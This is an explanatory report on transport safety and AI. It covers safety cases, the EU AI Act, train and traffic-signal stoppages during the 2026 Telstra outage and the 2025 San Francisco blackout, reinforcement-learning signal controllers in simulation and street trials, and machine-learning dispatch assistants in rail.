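The research institute Fraunhofer IKS led the work on the safety case. It used Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that splits a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. For example, the claim that a train detects people in time might depend on claims about the camera's range, the training data and the network's error rate. An assessor can then dispute one link without rejecting the whole argument.

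*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out a companion method and illustrates it with a driverless regional train. Engineers list the known weaknesses of AI components and look for evidence that each is absent from their own component. This is more systematic than reporting a high test score, but it can address only the weaknesses on the list, a limit it shares with safety analyses of hand-written software.

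The project explored redundant designs and ways for the AI to evaluate its own performance. The standards institute DIN reports that the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The engineering association VDE started two specifications, one on terminology and one on operational design domains. These are useful foundations, but they also show how early the work is, since engineers were still agreeing on terms and on how to describe a train's operating conditions. The project produced an example of a safety case that an assessor could examine, but no approval for a train to carry passengers.

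### Road and rail under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats the two kinds of infrastructure differently. It classes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. For adaptive signals, oversight would have to mean monitoring the system and being able to override it.

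The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 suggest AI that adjusts traffic lights would be covered.

The Act lists main-line rail separately, among sectors with their own safety laws, so its high-risk duties don't apply there directly. EU lawmakers must instead take those duties into account when they write new technical rules for rail. The CENELEC standards therefore remain the more immediate obstacle to a learned component in train protection. For traffic signals, the Act requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness but, unlike SIL 4, sets no maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour.

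## Whether stopping contains a failure: evidence from network-wide stoppages

Under the SIL standards, a signalling computer that needlessly stops every train on a line has failed, but not dangerously, so the stoppage doesn't count against its tolerable hazard rate. Traffic engineers reason in much the same way when a faulty junction goes to flashing lights. The idea is that stopping contains a failure, because a stopped train can't run into anything. It rests on four assumptions:

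- Someone or something detects the fault.
- A safe state exists.
- Each train or junction can reach that state without help from the part that failed.
- Many of them can stay in it at the same time without serious harm.

These assumptions only partly held when a mobile phone network failed in Australia in July 2026 and when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025.

### A clock that went back to 2006

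At 2:50 a.m. on 8 July 2026, technicians in Melbourne restarted a time server belonging to Telstra, Australia's largest mobile provider, after replacing its chassis. The server took the date from a GPS card and passed it to other equipment in the mobile network. GPS satellites broadcast the week as a number from 0 to 1,023 and then start again, so a receiver has to know how many times the count has restarted. The card lacked the update that would have corrected its date, so it supplied one 1,024 weeks in the past, in November 2006, according to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), a review that Telstra commissioned.

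The server supplied a wrong date that looked valid. If it had stopped responding instead, the rest of the network could probably have used another clock. Equipment that takes its time from a network normally compares several sources and follows the majority, which is a good defence against one bad clock. But a redesign in 2020 had allowed Telstra's time servers to take the time from one another in a loop, so clocks that seemed independent were repeating the same error. Once most of them gave the year as 2006, the equipment accepted it.

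Telstra had time servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so it had spares. Technology Audit Partners concluded that redundancy alone doesn't protect a function that the whole network relies on, such as timing.

Staff took more than four hours to find and isolate the server. The first widely visible alarms came at 4:20 a.m., but support staff couldn't find a record of the night's work, and the two engineers involved were on compulsory rest. At its peak the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), an account of a Senate hearing.

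### Trains stopped, traffic lights kept working

At 6:44 a.m., V/Line, which runs regional trains in Victoria, announced it was halting its whole network. Trains already on the way ended their trips at the nearest station, Knight (2026) reported in *Telstra outage downs train lines*. The Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC), which manages 9,600 km of line in five states, also stopped its trains.

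The loss of voice radio is a more likely reason for V/Line's stoppage than a signalling failure, although Knight writes that V/Line's signalling runs on Telstra's 4G network. The Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Expects More Than Compensation From Telstra* (2026) blamed the failure of the train radio and interference with its backup. Cook's *Telstra outage disrupts national rail network* (2026) reports that ARTC ruled out a signalling fault on its own lines. ARTC's controllers talk to drivers over 4G, and it does not run trains it can't reliably contact.

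V/Line's trains also carried satellite phones, which were supposed to take over when 4G was unavailable. V/Line's chief executive, Will Tieppo, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that 4G still connected now and then during the outage, so the phones kept returning to standby. They checked for a 4G connection but not whether a call could get through. A complete loss of 4G would probably have done the railway less harm.

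The outage's effects on other transport varied widely with what each service needed from Telstra. The table combines Knight's report with InDaily's *Emergency calls, bill payments hit by Telstra outage* (2026). The restart times come from Transport Victoria's *V/Line train services resuming* (2026) and 94.9 Power FM's *Regional NSW TrainLink services resume* (2026).

| Service | What it needed from Telstra | What happened | Recovery |
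|---|---|---|---|
| V/Line trains | Radio between drivers and controllers | All stopped | From midday on 9 July |
| Trains on ARTC lines | The same | All stopped | ARTC had cleared normal running by early on 10 July |
| V/Line's replacement coaches | A mobile connection, according to V/Line | Very few ran | First recorded coach at 9:30 a.m. on 8 July |
| Melbourne's metro trains | Little, because they use a private network | Kept running | Not needed |
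| About 300 traffic lights in South Australia | A link to the control centre | Stayed lit on standard timings | Link restored the same day |

The coaches were meant to replace the trains, but they depended on the same mobile network.

The outage may have caused some congestion at traffic lights, as the loss of the central computer did in Hobart. The Science Media Centre's *Major Telstra outage hits phones, public transport, traffic lights, and card payments* collected expert reactions that day. Paul Gardner-Stephens of Flinders University praised the lights' fallback to a simpler sequence and criticised the regional railways for having nothing similar. He suggested the railways might use people and manual signalling on key routes. Hussein Dia of Swinburne University thought pausing trains was often the safest course when drivers and controllers couldn't talk.

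Dia's view is more convincing about the morning of the outage. A junction has everything it needs for safety in its own cabinet, and drivers can see one another. Manual signalling of trains requires a reliable way to pass messages, which the railway had lost. Even with phones, it carries risk: the 2011 Shanghai collision happened while staff were directing trains by phone. But Gardner-Stephens has a good point about the years before the outage. A railway with independent trackside phones and staff who had practised using them might have run a few trains slowly.

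None of these accounts mentions a collision or an injured rail passenger. But phone users had begun losing service at about 4 a.m., and any V/Line train that ran before the halt may have been out of contact without anyone knowing.

### Why the railway took a day longer than the phones

Telstra announced at 9:45 a.m. on 8 July that just under 90% of calls and data were getting through. V/Line's trains stayed stopped for another 26 hours, which brought the stoppage to a little over 29 hours. V/Line usually runs 2,500 services a week, so it probably lost more than 400.

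A phone network that works 90% of the time is of little use to a railway, though for an ordinary caller it is only a nuisance. If each call has a 90% chance of connecting, a controller who must warn ten drivers will reach them all on the first attempt only about 35% of the time. V/Line therefore ran its own tests before a staged return, according to bay 93.9's *V/Line services to slowly resume* (2026). ARTC tested contact with each train. This caution seems justified, since Telstra was still fixing remaining faults until 11 July.

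Bevan Slattery, a telecoms entrepreneur, blamed the railways for depending on a single mobile network designed to work 99.95% of the time, which allows about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. The 29-hour stoppage alone limits V/Line's availability for the year to 99.67%, so a railway that needs a day to restart can be much less reliable than the network it depends on. Slattery is right that V/Line and ARTC should have planned for an outage, but this one also resulted from poor maintenance, and Telstra has accepted the review's findings.

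Most of the harm to rail passengers came from losing the service. Annabelle Cleeland, a member of the state parliament, told the Yarrawonga Chronicle that people had missed medical appointments they had waited weeks for, and that students could not get home. Some passengers will have driven instead, which is generally more dangerous than taking a train. A crash on one of those journeys would appear in road statistics, and nobody would trace it to the railway's safe state.

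The failed phone network was a more direct danger. During the outage, 604 emergency calls, about 1% of the total, initially failed, although 172 of those callers later got through on other networks. Investigators found eight more failed calls, according to Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage*. Telstra's welfare checks identified no adverse outcomes. A senator spoke of a death after someone couldn't reach emergency services, but police denied that anyone had reported one, according to Cyber Daily's *Telstra finds secondary outage issue impacting 000* (2026).

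### San Francisco: cars waiting for permission

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, so they could not even fall back to their safe state. The city also had more driverless taxis than in earlier blackouts, most visibly those of Waymo, a sister company of Google.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Sometimes a car sent a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it could go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, or about one for every four dark signals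 crossed.

A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. They keep up easily with 30 a minute, but if requests double to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes, long enough to block a junction. Human drivers also had to stop at each dark signal, but they didn't all need an answer from the same office before moving off.

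The stopped cars then blocked other vehicles. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Lurie, the mayor, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a city supervisor recalled that fire engines and buses were stuck behind the cars. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline for emergency crews, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. At the same hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that first responders had done too much of the work of moving disabled cars.

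One stopped car is usually safe for its passengers and a small problem for a city. Hundreds of stoppages during a blackout can delay a fire crew, and testing cars one at a time would not reveal this. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. On his reading, the event is poor evidence against learned driving software, because a car with hand-written rules that requested remote help in the same way could have ended up in the same queue.

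Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks Waymo had added as a precaution, so the company will need to watch for more mistakes at those junctions.

Public transport was also slow to recover. City trains couldn't enter the subway tunnels, and the mayor announced at about 9 p.m. that service was resuming (CBS News, 2025). Two days later, about 11,600 electricity customers still had no power and the subway was still disrupted (SFist, 2025). City staff had meanwhile restored power to several junctions where an all-way stop would have been especially confusing (SFMTA, *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times*).

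### When a stopped train is in danger

V/Line's trains could at least reach a station, but the blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left many electric trains stranded between stations, and some passengers waited hours for help. A train can stop without outside power, but its air conditioning and lighting may last only as long as its batteries. On a hot day, a crowded train with sealed windows may become dangerous long before a rescue locomotive arrives. If passengers climb down onto the track, controllers have to stop nearby trains, stranding their passengers too.

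Stopping a train can be the wrong response when there is smoke in a tunnel. In January 2015 a Washington Metro train stopped near L'Enfant Plaza station in a tunnel that was filling with smoke from an electrical fault, and one passenger died. If a train can still move, taking it to a station or out of the tunnel is often safer.

Automatic train protection (ATP) can't easily make that choice, because it normally has no information about smoke. A slow fallback mode helps, because at the Victoria line's original fallback limit of 10 mph, a train 500 metres from a platform would reach it in just under two minutes. But the driver has to be able to see any train ahead, which may be impossible in smoke. A driverless train needs someone at the control centre to allow the movement, over a link the fire may have damaged.

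### Shared parts and systems that cannot stop

Stopping limits how hard trains can hit one another, but not how many trains stop or for how long. Those depend mainly on what the trains share. A railway can look for weak points by checking whether trains need each shared service (telecoms, power, timing, software) to detect a fault, stop safely or restart. V/Line's trains, for example, could stop without Telstra but needed it to restart.

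Timing errors are easy to overlook because a wrong clock can appear to work. South Australia's traffic lights kept running on standard timings when they lost their link. If junctions like these took the date from the faulty network, they would still have the right day of the week, because the error was exactly 1,024 weeks. But daylight saving time applies there in November and not in July, so a controller that adjusted its own clock for the season could run its rush-hour plan an hour off, and a conflict monitor would not detect the error.

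Shared software can disable the fallback along with the normal controls, as New York's interrupted update apparently did. Keeping an older, tested version of the fallback program in each cabinet, where a central update can't overwrite it, would reduce this risk.

The power stations on an electricity grid can't all shut down safely at once. Each disconnects when the voltage gets too high, to protect its equipment. In the Iberian blackout, plants disconnected as the voltage rose, their loss pushed it higher still, and more plants disconnected. Each disconnection protected the plant's equipment, but together they helped bring down the grid. The problem is different for an aircraft in flight, which can't stop safely as a train can and must keep some form of control until it lands.

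Learned controllers could make mass stoppages more likely if designers train them to stop or call for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. This precaution is sensible for one junction or train, but a storm or blackout would look unfamiliar to every copy of the controller on the same day, so the operator has to plan for all of them calling for help at once.

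## Reinforcement-learning signal control in simulation and on the street

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to traffic signals for more than two decades, and in simulators it often beats ordinary control. Few learned controllers have run real junctions, and developers or their partners reported most of the results. In Cambridge, motor traffic moved about as well under a learned controller as under recently recalibrated signals.

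### How a network learns to control a junction

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for a simulated crossroads with eight phases. Each phase covers one movement, such as the eastbound left turn, and two compatible phases run at a time. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The simulator supplies the state, which is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current phases have been green.
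2. A neural network gives a probability to each of eight actions, which are the pairs of phases that can run together. Rules written by engineers exclude any pair that isn't allowed at that moment, and the program picks from the rest.
3. The simulator moves the traffic forward to the next decision and calculates the reward. It divides each vehicle's delay by 300 seconds, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front, so ten cars delayed by 30 seconds each give a reward of −1.
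4. A second network predicts future rewards. If an action turns out better than predicted, training makes it more likely in similar states, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The training method discourages changing a probability by more than about 20% in one update, which keeps learning stable.

Kwesiga and colleagues trained their network for 5,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, or almost seven months of continuous traffic, although the reward levelled off long before the end. Early in training, the network's choices are close to random, so a city could hardly let it learn this way on real drivers.

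### A rule that engineers can also write

Some learned controllers use a quantity called pressure, the queue on the roads leading into a junction minus the queue on the roads leading out. Suppose a junction has two phases:

| Phase | Cars queuing upstream | Cars queuing downstream | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| East–west | 18 | 12 | 6 |

North–south has the higher pressure, so it gets the green even though the east–west queue is longer. Cars released east or west would soon join another queue.

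An engineer can write this rule in a line of code. The resulting controller is MaxPressure, which did well with noisy sensors but badly with missing ones. A network trained to reduce pressure could learn something better, such as holding a green for a platoon that is about to arrive. But if it only learns the same subtraction, the city gets the same timings from a program that is much harder to inspect. Anyone testing a learned controller should therefore compare it with MaxPressure as well as with older signals.

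### Results when demand changes

Kwesiga and colleagues compared their network with actuated control, which extends or ends greens by fixed rules when detectors register traffic. They optimised the actuated settings for each traffic pattern, so this was a fairly strong baseline. On the pattern used in training, the network cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement.

These gains come from one invented junction with no right turns and the simulator's default driving behaviour. The network also received an exact count of the vehicles in every lane, which is available at few real junctions.

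The team then tested two networks on traffic patterns that were not in either network's training. They had trained one on pattern A alone and the other on patterns A, B and C. On pattern D, which differed most from A, the first network delayed eastbound traffic more than actuated control did. The second performed better than actuated control on most movements, but left turns from the north and south, with only 60 vehicles an hour each, took slightly longer.

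Varied training evidently helped, but the comparison slightly favours the second network because it trained on patterns closer to the test. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, D was 0.603 away from A but only 0.349 away from B.

Left-turning drivers wait longer because the network is rewarded for reducing total delay. Making 60 drivers an hour wait 20 seconds longer adds 1,200 vehicle-seconds of delay, while saving three seconds for each of 600 drivers removes 1,800. Surtrac also minimises total delay, so its objective favours the same trade-off.

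In a second simulation, the size of the gain from learning depended on the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) used hourly traffic counts from Kuwait to model one junction. The learned controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed timings and by 34% compared with actuated control. These figures imply that actuated control, which involved no learning, cut delay by about 18% compared with fixed timings (1 − 0.54/0.66). The learned controller's gains persisted when traffic rose or fell by 15% and when a controller trained on weekdays ran at the weekend.

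### Sim2Signal: moving from one simulator to another

A street can differ from the training simulator in many ways besides changed demand, and *Sim2Signal* tests many of them. Its designers trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and moved them to another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They first adjusted the two simulators until a controller's average journey time differed by no more than about 19 seconds between them. Then they introduced one kind of mismatch, or gap, at a time.

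The benchmark has 33 settings and ten road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China, each with one to 16 signals. It tests 18 remedies on two learned controllers. The table splits the action gap into two parts because their results differed.

| Gap | What differed in the second simulator | Settings | How the remedies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, broken or short-range detectors | 16 | Most helped on average, but not reliably |
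| Action: delay | Signal changes took effect 20 to 60 seconds late | 4 | The best recovered most of the loss |
| Action: forbidden changes | Real American signal rules limited the order or length of phases | 5 | All helped |
| Transition | Heavier vehicles, rain or snow changed how people drove | 4 | Most helped on average, but not reliably |
| Reward | The city cared about something else, such as emissions or safety | 4 | One of three helped, and the other two did worse than no remedy |

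Delaying the controllers' actions harmed performance most. The controllers made a decision every ten seconds, so with a 60-second delay, six decisions were always pending. A controller that selected a green light would receive six more readings of a growing queue before the lights changed, and might keep selecting green long after it had scheduled enough. The delay is realistic because some cities display a countdown before the lights change.

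The two methods that worked predicted what the traffic would look like when the change took effect. Training under the delay without such a prediction recovered little of the lost performance. Both methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds but still helped when it was 60.

Some remedies meant to make controllers more robust made journeys longer. At one junction in Ingolstadt, Germany, the average journey under mild sensor noise took 40 seconds with no remedy. Training the controller under deliberately varied conditions, which had helped elsewhere, raised the average to 108 seconds. When detectors failed, even the best remedy sometimes made journeys longer.

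Applying no remedy for sensor errors could be far worse. At a junction modelled on Bullhead City, Arizona, larger errors raised the average journey time under one learned controller from about two minutes to 24, and only 326 vehicles got through in an hour. The same varied training that failed in Ingolstadt raised the flow to 1,371 vehicles an hour and cut the average journey to 135 seconds. MaxPressure averaged 130 seconds with the same noise and no remedy, and fixed timings averaged 183 seconds.

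The reward tests also exposed a mistake in how the designers first measured fairness, which was by comparing how many vehicles had left each approach. In a complete jam hardly any vehicles leave, so the counts are nearly equal, and a controller that caused gridlock scored better than one that divided green time fairly. The designers fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting. Drivers on a street would have noticed such a flaw quickly, but a subtler one could go unnoticed for years.

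*Sim2Signal* tests transfer between two simulators. It leaves out pedestrians, and because SUMO turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, it can measure safety only through near misses between a car and the one ahead. Some remedies for poor transfer needed up to 100 hours of trial running in the simulator treated as "real", which a city might not allow on its streets. The benchmark is good evidence that a controller can fail when conditions change, but its results can't be used to predict what would happen at a particular junction.

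### Greater Manchester and Cambridge

The British company VivaCity began one of the earliest street trials. It started at one junction in Greater Manchester in January 2020 and added two neighbouring junctions in the middle of the year, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. By 2021 a single learned controller was running five junctions on a main road, according to the company's account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*.

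VivaCity trained the controller in a simulation calibrated with data from its own sensors. On the street, a learned detection system recognises nine kinds of road user in camera footage, and the trained controller uses this data to choose the signal phase.

At one junction the system ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring, alternating with the existing control for comparison. Software alerted staff to faults or poor performance. VivaCity reported early results of 30% shorter journeys on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government programme, later gave a figure of 23% for one junction in Salford and described four years of trials at 15 junctions. VivaCity had planned to reach 20 junctions by the end of 2021.

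The condition of the old signals could explain much of this. VivaCity argues that SCOOT's performance often falls by up to 30% over time because recalibrating it is expensive. If the signals in the comparison had declined in this way, recalibration alone might have produced a similar gain. According to CITTI Magazine's *Green means go*, the transport authority chose an area with SCOOT and MOVA partly to allow a direct comparison, but the published figures don't include the date of the last recalibration.

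The Cambridge pilot is a better test because MOVA, the system used for comparison, had just been recalibrated. VivaCity's chief executive, Mark Nicholson, said motor traffic had similar journey times under the two systems. He claimed instead that VivaCity's system was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists, which makes it easier to give them priority. A city could get some of that benefit by using the new sensors with a written rule.

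### Lemgo

The Fraunhofer institute IOSB-INA ran a trial in Lemgo, Germany, as part of a 30-month project that ended in August 2022. The institute's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) calls the trial the world's first use of reinforcement learning at a real junction. VivaCity's trials in Manchester, already under way in 2020, appear to contradict this.

This project, too, used learning for both detection and the choice of phase. The team trained a camera system on about 6,400 images to recognise cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, and trained the controller in a simulation of the junction. The reward was based on the travel times of vehicles and pedestrians, weighted separately. A separate safety layer enforced the signal rules.

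In *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, Müller (2024) reports nine comparisons with conventional control, each lasting from one to several hours. Average travel time fell by about 10%. Müller, who led the project, chose periods with very similar traffic, which was sensible, but the selection could have favoured the new controller. The cameras couldn't count cars queuing beyond their view, so the team also checked Google travel times over 300 metres in each direction, which fell too. This makes it less likely that the controller had simply moved the queue out of the cameras' view.

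### Beijing, Australia and commercial systems

The largest recent reported gains come from Beijing's Haidian district, where 19 junctions have AI signals. At 13 of them, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%, according to *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (人民網日本語版, 2026), an article in the Japanese edition of the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. A large AI model analyses the traffic and drafts about 200 sets of timing changes within 50 seconds, and green lights at busy junctions last 1 to 15 seconds longer. The article describes conventional signals as fixed all day. If that was the baseline, ordinary actuated control might have achieved much of the gain.

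The City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) announced a trial at one junction in Petrie, north of Brisbane. The trial will run from September 2026 to 2029, according to Man of Many. Information Age's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* reports that the installation will cost about A$170,000 and that the supplier, Swarco, claims its system shortens waits by more than 10%.

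In the City of Moreton Bay trial, cameras and laser scanners will recognise road users, and the new controller can give a green to individual movements without following a fixed sequence. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* describes AI as setting the sequence. The council refers to "both AI and advanced algorithms", so it is unclear whether the sequence comes from a trained network or a hand-written optimiser.

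The council will also shorten the time when every approach has a red light. That could reduce waiting without any AI, so a fair evaluation would also test the shorter interval with the old controller. The change also warrants a separate safety check, because the programme in Doha that reduced red-light running had lengthened this all-red time.

Commercial systems are often just as unclear. i24NEWS's *Can AI put an end to traffic jams?* (2026) reports that the Israeli company NoTraffic uses cameras, radar and AI to detect and classify road users, and that the company claims congestion fell by 30% to 50% in many deployments. One demonstration compared a recording of a junction before installation with one made two weeks later, at the same time and on the same weekday. A single pair of recordings can't separate the system's effect from ordinary variation. The i24NEWS report explains the learned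 detection but not how the software picks the next phase.

A trial in Manly, Sydney, uses AI to process thermal-camera data about pedestrians for adaptive traffic lights. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* credits the trial with a 34% fall in people stepping out on a flashing red signal. The system appears to feed the output of learned detection into a conventional controller.

| Place or system | Junctions | Duration | Compared with | Source of the result | Where the learning is |
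|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | 15 | Four years of trials | Existing signals | Developer, for the 30% figure | Detection and choice of phase |
| Cambridge | Pilot | Not stated | Recalibrated MOVA | Developer | Detection and choice of phase |
| Lemgo | 1 | Nine periods of one to several hours | Conventional control | Developer, with a check against Google data | Detection and choice of phase |
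| Haidian, Beijing | 19, with results for 13 | Since 2025 | Apparently fixed timings | State media, no evaluator named | Traffic analysis and draft timings |
| Petrie, Australia | 1 | Planned to 2029 | No results yet | No results yet | Detection, perhaps choice of phase |
| NoTraffic | Several cities | Not stated | Earlier signals | Company | Detection, perhaps choice of phase |

None of these accounts describes a controller that keeps training on the street. VivaCity's system adapts to changes in demand, but a network with fixed weights can do that because its inputs change. Keeping the weights fixed also means that earlier tests remain relevant.

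### Why few cities use learned control

Sensors are difficult and expensive to install. The Lemgo team planned to equip ten junctions but equipped only one because of the work involved. They couldn't run permanent cables to the sensors, and one of their wireless links kept dropping out. The Petrie trial cost A$170,000, or roughly US$120,000. That is about four times the average cost per junction that American agencies reported for adaptive signals in 2012, not adjusted for inflation. The cost of a trial includes new hardware and setup, so later junctions should cost less.

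Signal rules limit a learned controller's freedom to choose phases, which is part of its appeal. In three of *Sim2Signal*'s settings, real American signal plans ruled out about 43% of the possible phase changes. In Lemgo, Müller's team also blocked some changes that would have shortened journeys but confused or irritated drivers. Engineers had to write these rules by hand because they were very hard to express in the reward.

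Liability and explanation probably matter too. Suppose a driver on a side street waits three minutes, runs the light and hits someone. If SCATS set the timings, an engineer can show a court the measured traffic and the weights behind the decision. If a neural network set them, the engineer has no written reason to show. The city could still prove that every green and red stayed within legal limits, but that doesn't explain why the side street had to wait.

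The goals of a learned controller, at least, can be public. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, argues that the hard part is deciding whose time matters most, for example when cars, a school bus and children on foot are all waiting to cross. Lemgo's reward had one weight for vehicles and another for pedestrians, and a council could debate those weights without understanding the network. But a reasonable goal can still reward bad behaviour, as *Sim2Signal* showed with its fairness measure.

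The Cambridge result may be the biggest commercial problem for learned control. If a learned controller only matches a well-tuned MOVA system, a city with good signals has little reason to pay for new sensors and adopt a program it can't easily explain. A city that rarely retunes its signals has more to gain, provided the learned controller doesn't need retraining just as often.

There are signs that learned control is moving closer to use on the street. Cities already buy cameras to count pedestrians and cyclists, so some of the sensing it needs will be in place anyway. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a controller within the phase rules of ordinary American signals, and *Sim2Signal* cites 2026 work in which Zhang and colleagues connected a commercial signal controller to a simulator. SCATS documents describe planned trials in which AI adapts the timings. Brisbane will spend up to A$15 million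 on AI control of a network of signals, according to the Russian news agency PRIME (2026).

Progress in Germany has been slower. The successor to the Lemgo project covered several linked junctions in Bremerhaven, but Fraunhofer IOSB-INA planned to evaluate them only in simulation (*Project KISLEK*). Eckel (2025), at another Fraunhofer institute, wrote in *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* that a real-world test was realistic in the near future. Cities are adopting learned detection faster than learned choice of phase, presumably because they can add a camera without giving up their existing control rules.

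### Incidents

None of the accounts of these street trials mentions a crash or a dangerous fault caused by a learned controller. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of the accounts come from developers, sponsors or short news reports. A crash after a long red would also probably be recorded as a driver's mistake.

The trials are too small to show that dangerous failures are rare. If all 15 junctions in Greater Manchester had run under learned control for a full year without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be as high as one per junction every five years (3/15 = 0.2 a year). The junctions may have spent far less time than that under learned control, but the published accounts don't give the hours for each one. VivaCity's alerts could provide better evidence if the company published how often they went off, what caused them and how often the junction had to return to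 its old controller.

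## Machine learning in rail operations: rescheduling, obstacle detection and maintenance

Railways have begun to use machine learning to reorder delayed trains, detect obstacles on the track and predict equipment faults. Staff still decide whether to follow its advice on reordering trains. Obstacle detection is much more directly linked to braking, but so far only in tests. Maintenance predictions don't control trains, but they can become dangerous if they replace inspections.

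### Two late trains and one track

Suppose two late trains approach a single-track section from opposite ends, and each needs six minutes to cross it. Train A arrives at 10:00 and train B at 10:02. B waits four minutes if A goes first, and A waits eight if B does, so sending A first causes less delay to these two trains. But if making B wait also delays two other trains at the next junction by three minutes each, sending A first causes ten minutes of delay in total, compared with eight for sending B first.

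Ten trains could use a section of track in more than 3.6 million different orders, not counting other routes or platforms. Dispatchers have to choose within minutes and have usually relied on experience.

Mathematical optimisation can help them, as it does at road junctions. A program called a solver searches for the plan with the least delay that satisfies the limits on running times, track capacity and safe gaps between trains. It also calculates a bound, a total delay that no plan could go below, which shows how far its best plan so far could be from the ideal.

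Germany's rail infrastructure manager, DB InfraGO, uses this method in a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain that the solver has 60 seconds to find a plan, and that the system uses the plan only if it is within 10% of the proven best. The company decided against a purely learned system because it must treat all train operators equally and would struggle to explain why a neural network had favoured one operator's train over another's.

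Machine learning has a small role in ADA-PMB. The solver starts with hints, which come mostly from its previous plan because traffic changes little between runs. When that plan doesn't help with a train, a model trained on past traffic predicts the train's speed profile. The solver can ignore any hint, so a bad one may waste time but can't remove a safety constraint. In slides from September 2025, Richta (2025) puts the performance gain at up to about 10%. DB InfraGO also tested a model that predicts when two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant gain and is not in use.

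### Who has to accept the advice

A dispatcher accepts or rejects each ADA-PMB recommendation. If the dispatcher accepts it, a signaller checks that it is safe and either carries it out or refuses. The interlocking still sets the route, so bad advice can cause delay but not conflicting routes. On parts of the line from Munich to Lindau that no dispatcher monitors, the advice goes straight to the signaller, so only one person checks it.

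DB InfraGO has introduced the system in four regions, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. The company plans to build it into dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027 and replace their phone calls to signallers with digital messages. This should save time when many trains are late, but it removes a conversation in which a dispatcher or signaller might have noticed a problem.

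In 7,183 of 10,231 cases (70%) around Frankfurt, staff followed the advice about which train should join a line first. Trains that ran in the recommended order did about 100 seconds better against the timetable on average, though the effect varied widely between locations. The 70% and 100-second figures already appeared in Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), so they don't reflect later improvements.

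The 100 seconds may overstate the benefit. Dispatchers may reject the advice mostly in difficult situations, where trains would have lost time anyway. They would also sometimes have chosen the recommended order without help. A fairer test would switch the recommendations on and off at random and compare the delays.

Deutsche Bahn's second tool, KI Dispo, relies more on learning. It uses reinforcement learning and a simulation of the network to advise the train operator's own dispatchers, and shows them the likely effects up to an hour ahead. The dispatcher "retains full authority to act". This appears to be the tool that Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* credits with making up delays of up to eight minutes on Stuttgart's suburban railway, the S-Bahn. The company gives no average.

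### Learned dispatching against optimisation

*Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) rates several reinforcement-learning methods as fast enough for real-time use and moderately robust. It rates one optimisation method for a mixed passenger and freight line as too slow and less robust. ADA-PMB shows that optimisation can be fast enough on mixed lines if the area is small. DB InfraGO divides the network into sections and often plans only 20 or 30 minutes ahead.

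Fully learned dispatching still has trouble with dense traffic. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), some of them Swiss Federal Railways staff, trained one neural network to decide when each train should set off and another to choose its route. They tested the two together in Flatland, a simplified railway simulator. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and on average no more than four were deadlocked, meaning that they permanently blocked one another.

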